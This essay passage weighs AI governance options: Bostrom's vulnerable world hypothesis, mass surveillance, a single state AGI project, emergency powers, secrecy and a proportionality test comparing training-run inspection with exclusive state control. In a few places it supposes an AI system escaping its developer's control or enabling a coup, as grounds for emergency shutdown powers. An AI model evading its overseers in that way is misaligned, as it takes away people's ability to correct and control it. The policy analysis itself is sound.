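His main example is a world in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Real nuclear weapons require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce. A government in that world might ban physics research, but the secret would leak or scientists abroad would rediscover it. It might confiscate glass, but pieces would remain everywhere. A few people would use the method and destroy many cities.

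Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes in certain ways. He describes three features of the present world that create the danger. Police cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes. States cannot reliably solve global problems when their vital security interests are at stake. People's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

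Bostrom defines "devastation" as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. Today 15% would be 1.2 billion people. Humanity could recover from that, so the hypothesis can be true even if no technology threatens extinction. He sets the threshold there because even people who distrust state surveillance would presumably accept much more of it to prevent destruction on that scale.

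The argument also depends on milder remedies not being enough. Restricting materials would not work if they were already widely available. Halving the number of people who want mass destruction might cut the risk from easily made weapons by only 5% or 10%, since a few such people could be enough to cause it. Bostrom concludes that a general defence would require both policing that stops almost every attempt and global governance strong enough to restrain states. Policing alone would not help if, for instance, rival states each launched an unsafe superintelligence because they feared losing a race.

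Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also does not say whether more surveillance and global governance would be good overall. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks in some biology laboratories and letting only a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order.

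In *Democratising Risk*, a chapter based on their 2021 paper, Cremer and Kemp (2024) find these caveats inadequate. They point out that Bostrom's summary for policymakers refers to "a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", and fear that aspiring autocrats could use such ideas to subvert democracy. They also think he gives up too quickly on stopping dangerous technologies. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 convention then banned hostile weather modification and seems to have curtailed further research. However, countries had much less to gain from controlling the rain than they have from advanced AI.

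According to a summary of Hanson (2018) in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and sees dangers in relying too heavily on governance.

Whether the argument applies to AI depends on how easily people can obtain a dangerous system. Companies need enormous data centres to train the most advanced models, so training, like producing plutonium, is something few people can do. But once someone has stolen or published a model, others can copy it and run it on far less hardware. The argument therefore supports guarding a few large sites more strongly than watching everyone, at least while dangerous models remain there.

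### Monitoring computers and people

Inspectors who monitor large data centres could discover training runs that are secret or break a safety rule. The inspections would give a regulator more power over a few companies, but a legislature could undo this by ending them.

Monitoring of large training runs might expand to smaller ones. Suppose the computation needed to train a dangerous model halves every year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^23 in ten years. To keep catching such models, the regulator would have to monitor training runs a thousand times smaller, which many more companies and universities could afford. If the trend continued, the regulator would eventually have to monitor ordinary computer users.

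Bostrom describes how complete monitoring of people might work. Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, AI software would check the recordings, and officers would send police or a drone if they saw something suspicious. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world GDP.

The system would also have to be extremely reliable. If one person in a million wanted to cause mass destruction, there would be about 8,000 such people worldwide. A system that stopped 99.9% of them would miss eight. Civilisation could survive that if each could destroy one city, but not if each could release a pathogen that killed everyone. If the system wrongly accused one innocent person in 10,000, it would accuse 800,000, or a hundred for every real plotter. Bostrom thinks the public might support imprisoning that many innocent people for each plotter after a few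 major cities had been destroyed.

Cremer and Kemp reply that there is little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. That record is only weak evidence about a system that would monitor far more. Their stronger point is that the states and technology companies that control surveillance often create the dangerous technologies themselves. The system would increase their power over the public without doing much to restrain them.

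Monitoring people would be hard to undo. Anyone campaigning to repeal the law would be wearing a camera, and the cameras would still exist after a repeal. Bostrom considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off, but admits that this would create the means for "turnkey totalitarianism". Requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone could use it might lower that risk. He says more work is needed to find out how likely this is to succeed in practice.

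### A single state-led AI project

Some people call for a Manhattan Project for AI, in which a government would merge the leading AI companies into one project. The main benefit would be to end the race among those companies. If five companies each had an independent 5% chance of losing control of a dangerous system, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 23%. A single project would be safer in this respect if its own chance of losing control were below 23%.

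Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* concludes that it is very unclear whether centralising Western AGI development would be good overall. Western companies would race less against one another, but the effect on the race with China is uncertain. Pooling computing power could speed up American work, and China might speed up in response. A single project would have fewer systems to protect from theft, but the overall effect on security is also unclear.

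Forethought tentatively guesses that having a single Western project to develop advanced AI would be bad because it would concentrate power. No other Western project would have comparable systems, the rest of the world would have less access to advanced AI, and the developers would be more closely tied to the US government. The US would also lose the rival companies that might detect or resist an AI-enabled coup. How much worse this would be depends on whether checks and balances could work inside a single project, and on how concentrated power would become without one. The forum post *AI centralization and the One Ring* deliberately gives only the case against centralisation, but it concedes that high safety standards may be harder to maintain with many developers.

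A decision to give one agency control of the only superintelligent systems might be impossible to reverse. A legislature can usually close an agency by cutting off its money, but this agency might not need the legislature's money. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers a case in which AI improves so quickly that the first group to build AGI can decide the world's future. That group could hand power back by publishing its models or passing them to political leaders, but it could also choose not to.

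The original Manhattan Project shows how a project can outlast the reason for it. Many of its scientists justified their work by the danger that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first, but they kept working after Germany's defeat. Those who later wanted international control of atomic energy had little influence over it. Forethought recommends that researchers try to improve whichever arrangement emerges, instead of trying to make a single project more likely. That seems sensible while it is so unclear whether a single project would be better on balance.

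### Emergency powers

In a state of emergency, the executive can act without the usual approval from lawmakers or courts. This could lower the risk from an AI system that had escaped its developer's control, for example by letting officials shut down data centres within hours. According to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, about 90% of the world's constitutions already have rules for emergencies.

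States of emergency are difficult to end. In the United States, a Senate committee formed in 1973 found four outdated emergencies still in effect, including a banking emergency Franklin Roosevelt had declared in 1933, as Becky Little recounts for History.com. Congress then passed the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) explains that an emergency under the Act ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. Congress can also end one earlier.

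The one-year limit has not stopped presidents from keeping some emergencies in force for decades. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 33 emergencies that presidents declared between November 1979 and mid-September 2001. Nine of them were still in force in June 2026, more than 24 years later. The oldest dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979. Most of the nine deal with sanctions or trade and do little to restrict Americans' political rights. Even so, they show that an expiry date is a weak limit when the person who holds the powers can also renew them.

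Emergency powers can remain after the emergency ends. France declared a 12-day state of emergency after the terrorist attacks of 2015 and kept renewing it for two years. According to *Permanent Emergency*, a comparison of constitutions, Parliament turned exceptional measures into ordinary law just before the state of emergency expired in 2017.

Emergencies are also associated with damage to democracy. Lührmann and Rooney (2019), in *When Democracy has a Fever*, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. A later version of the study, *Autocratization by Decree*, puts the figure at 75%. At that rate, a democracy with a 4% chance of eroding in an ordinary year would have a 7% chance in a year under a state of emergency. But the emergency may not be the cause, since leaders who already want to weaken democracy have a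 reason to declare one. Lührmann and Rooney compare emergencies to a fever, which is a symptom of an illness but may also make it worse.

Strong institutions don't guarantee that leaders will obey the rules. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) judged 115 of 853 emergency declarations unlawful, and found autocracies more likely than democracies to violate their constitutions. But *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that during the Covid-19 pandemic, unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely among democracies, and that better rule of law was associated with a higher risk. According to *Emergencies* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2022), basic rights suffer more when emergencies are easier to declare. This suggests that a law on AI emergencies should define an emergency narrowly.

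### Secrecy on security grounds

Secrecy can keep dangerous knowledge from criminals and hostile states. If a model produced an easy way to make a pathogen deadlier, publishing the method would be reckless. But secrecy also gives power to the officials and executives who hold the information, because nobody else can check their claims.

Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, with help from spies. Bostrom says that without the spies it would have succeeded within another year or two, so perfect secrecy would have delayed it only that long. A similar delay in AI could be valuable if researchers used the time to make AI safer. But Cremer and Kemp doubt that nuclear secrecy did much to stop the weapons from spreading, and say that it weakened democratic control over the armed forces. The threat of sudden war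 was also used to justify letting the US president order a nuclear attack alone.

Secrecy can make safety measures harder to carry out. Bostrom describes how the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues not to publish research on nuclear chain reactions. They had little reason to listen unless he explained why, but explaining spread the dangerous idea further. A government that banned some kind of AI research for secret reasons would have the same trouble persuading scientists, and courts could not easily judge whether the ban was necessary.

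When in doubt, officials have good reason to withhold details such as a recipe for a pathogen, because they can still release them later, while publication can't be undone. But the public can't demand the release of information it doesn't know exists, so secrecy may last indefinitely unless someone outside the agency has to review it. An agency can usually withhold the details that would help an attacker and still disclose that an incident happened, who was affected and what the agency decided to do.

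### Experts and voters

More broadly, Cremer and Kemp object to a small group of experts deciding for everyone which risks to take. They argue that the most influential research on existential risk is based on moral views few people share, including the view that we should create as many happy lives as possible. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes this view. Billionaires fund much of the field, and some of its researchers advise governments. Such a group might accept universal surveillance to reduce existential risk when most people would not.

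Cremer and Kemp want ordinary citizens to deliberate about policies on existential risk and approve them. They consider this fairer because those citizens will bear the risk. They also cite research in which diverse groups solved problems more accurately than less diverse ones, even when the diverse groups' members were individually less accurate. And they expect voters to block extreme plans, because few people would support a policy that might kill them.

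However, voters may undervalue protection against disasters they have never experienced. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year. A government that ignores the risk has a 96% chance of completing a four-year term without a disaster, so voters will probably see only the money it saved. Over 40 years, the chance of at least one disaster is 33%. Bostrom argues that the will to take strong preventive action may never form without spectacular warnings. The campaign test in which messages about extinction did worst gives this some support.

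Cremer and Kemp reply that citizens are often more cautious than their governments. Surveys show little public support for using nuclear weapons, for example, and many experts complain that people are too afraid of nuclear power and genetically modified crops. These examples show that voters can care about unfamiliar dangers, but their concern may not match the size of the danger. People who are too afraid of nuclear power might still underestimate a more serious threat.

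Estimates of extinction risk from AI range from below 1% to about 50%, so even if experts made the decisions, someone would have to choose which experts to trust. A better arrangement is for elected lawmakers to appoint a specialist agency to prepare for rare disasters, limit its powers and keep the ability to take them back. Voters wouldn't need to think about the danger every year, but they could still remove an agency that abused its position.

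### A test for intrusive measures

Courts in many countries apply a test of proportionality when a government restricts people's rights. A version for AI safety measures could ask six questions:

1. Is there good reason to believe that the measure would reduce the risk?
2. Would a less intrusive measure work about as well?
3. Is the reduction in risk worth what people would lose, including any new risk the measure creates?
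4. Does the measure end on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it?
5. Can an independent body see the evidence and stop the measure?
6. Can the people it affects challenge it?

A measure can be the least intrusive one that works and still be disproportionate. If only universal surveillance could prevent a disaster with a one-in-a-billion chance of happening, a government should probably accept the risk.

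Expiry dates on emergency powers were common during the pandemic. Lex-Atlas: Covid-19's *Emergency Powers Data* reports that emergency declarations expired after 15 days in Portugal and six months in Finland unless renewed. But the American emergencies show that a date alone isn't enough. Westminster Foundation for Democracy's *Sunset clauses and post-legislative scrutiny* identifies reviews of emergency law as central to making expiry dates work. Lawmakers need to know what a measure has achieved before they vote to renew it, and that assessment should come from someone other than the agency that uses the powers.

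### Inspection and state control compared

A government that wants to prevent a very large training run from producing a system nobody can control could require companies to report such runs in advance and admit inspectors. The inspectors could halt a run for 14 days but would need a court's approval to halt it for longer, and the law would expire after three years. Alternatively, the government could give a single state project the exclusive right to carry out such runs.

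| Question | Reporting and inspection | Exclusive state control |
|---|---|---|
| Would it reduce the risk? | Probably, if inspectors can recognise danger and stop a run | It would end the race at home, but the state project could fail too |
| Is there a less intrusive way? | Voluntary reporting is milder, but a company can withdraw from it | Inspection is milder, and the government hasn't tried it |
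| Is it worth the losses? | Companies lose some time and privacy | Companies lose their business, and the state gains power over everyone |
| Does it end on a fixed date? | Yes, and companies still have their staff and computers | A law could set a date, but the state might by then have the only advanced systems |
| Can an independent body review it? | Yes, a court can see the evidence and overrule the inspectors | Only if the project gives the reviewers full access |
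| Can people challenge it? | Companies can appeal, and outside experts can dispute the findings | Few outsiders would know enough to do so |

Inspection can pass the test if lawmakers write the details well, and parts of it resemble laws already in force. Exclusive control fails on the second question unless there is good evidence that inspection cannot work. Its other weaknesses arise mainly because no one outside the project has similar systems and knowledge.

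State control might still reduce the risk of extinction more, so the comparison also depends on how bad it would be to lose self-government. Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk of extinction is 2%, and that inspection would cut it to 1.2% and state control to 0.8%. Suppose the risk of a permanent dictatorship is 0.05% under inspection and 1% under state control. Compared with inspection, state control then lowers the risk of extinction by 0.4 percentage points but raises the risk of dictatorship by 0.95 points. It is the better choice only if a permanent dictatorship would be less than about 42% as bad as extinction.

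Better safeguards could change the result. For example, several countries could run the project together, and its systems could require approval from more than one of them before being used for a new purpose. If that lowered the risk of dictatorship to 0.3%, state control would be the better option on the same figures. Its extra 0.4 points of protection would exceed the extra 0.25 points of dictatorship risk, even if dictatorship were as bad as extinction. But inspection might also improve with more staff and experience, so the government would still have a reason to try it first.

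### When danger is near and review is slow

One answer is that the test has to be set aside in a crisis. Bostrom imagines a case in which a published discovery lets almost anyone cause mass destruction, leaving only hours or days to respond. A court might need weeks to hear the evidence. If an AI system had a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each day it ran, leaving it running during a 30-day review would add about 3 percentage points of risk. A government that waited would expose people to a much greater danger than the one the procedure is meant to protect them from.

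One argument is that new powers need the most scrutiny when a threat seems urgent, because fear makes it easier for leaders to demand powers they wouldn't otherwise get. Cremer and Kemp point to the Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the September 11 attacks and which still broadly underpins its surveillance network. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which governments that used more emergency provisions had higher death tolls, even after accounting for the disaster's severity and size. The study doesn't prove that these powers caused more deaths, since frightened or overwhelmed governments may use more of them, but it is a reason not to assume that giving governments more power makes people safer.

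Much of this conflict disappears if review can come after the first response. Lawmakers could decide in advance who may halt a training run, on what evidence and for how long. Officials could then act within an hour, a judge could examine the decision within days, and the halt would end after two weeks unless the legislature voted to extend it. Bostrom makes the related argument that a careful surveillance system built in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one built in a panic.

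False alarms make it especially important that the first response can be undone. Suppose only one alarm in ten is real. If each alarm leads to a 14-day halt, the nine false ones cause 18 weeks of delay in total. But a single false alarm is enough to end self-government if the response is a permanent transfer of power to the state.

The two answers still conflict if a temporary halt would fail and only an irreversible measure could prevent extinction. Someone who puts survival first would accept the measure if the evidence were strong enough, but someone who puts self-government first might refuse or demand nearly certain proof, because a leader who wanted permanent power would describe the situation the same way. Preparing reversible measures early makes it less likely that a government will face that choice.
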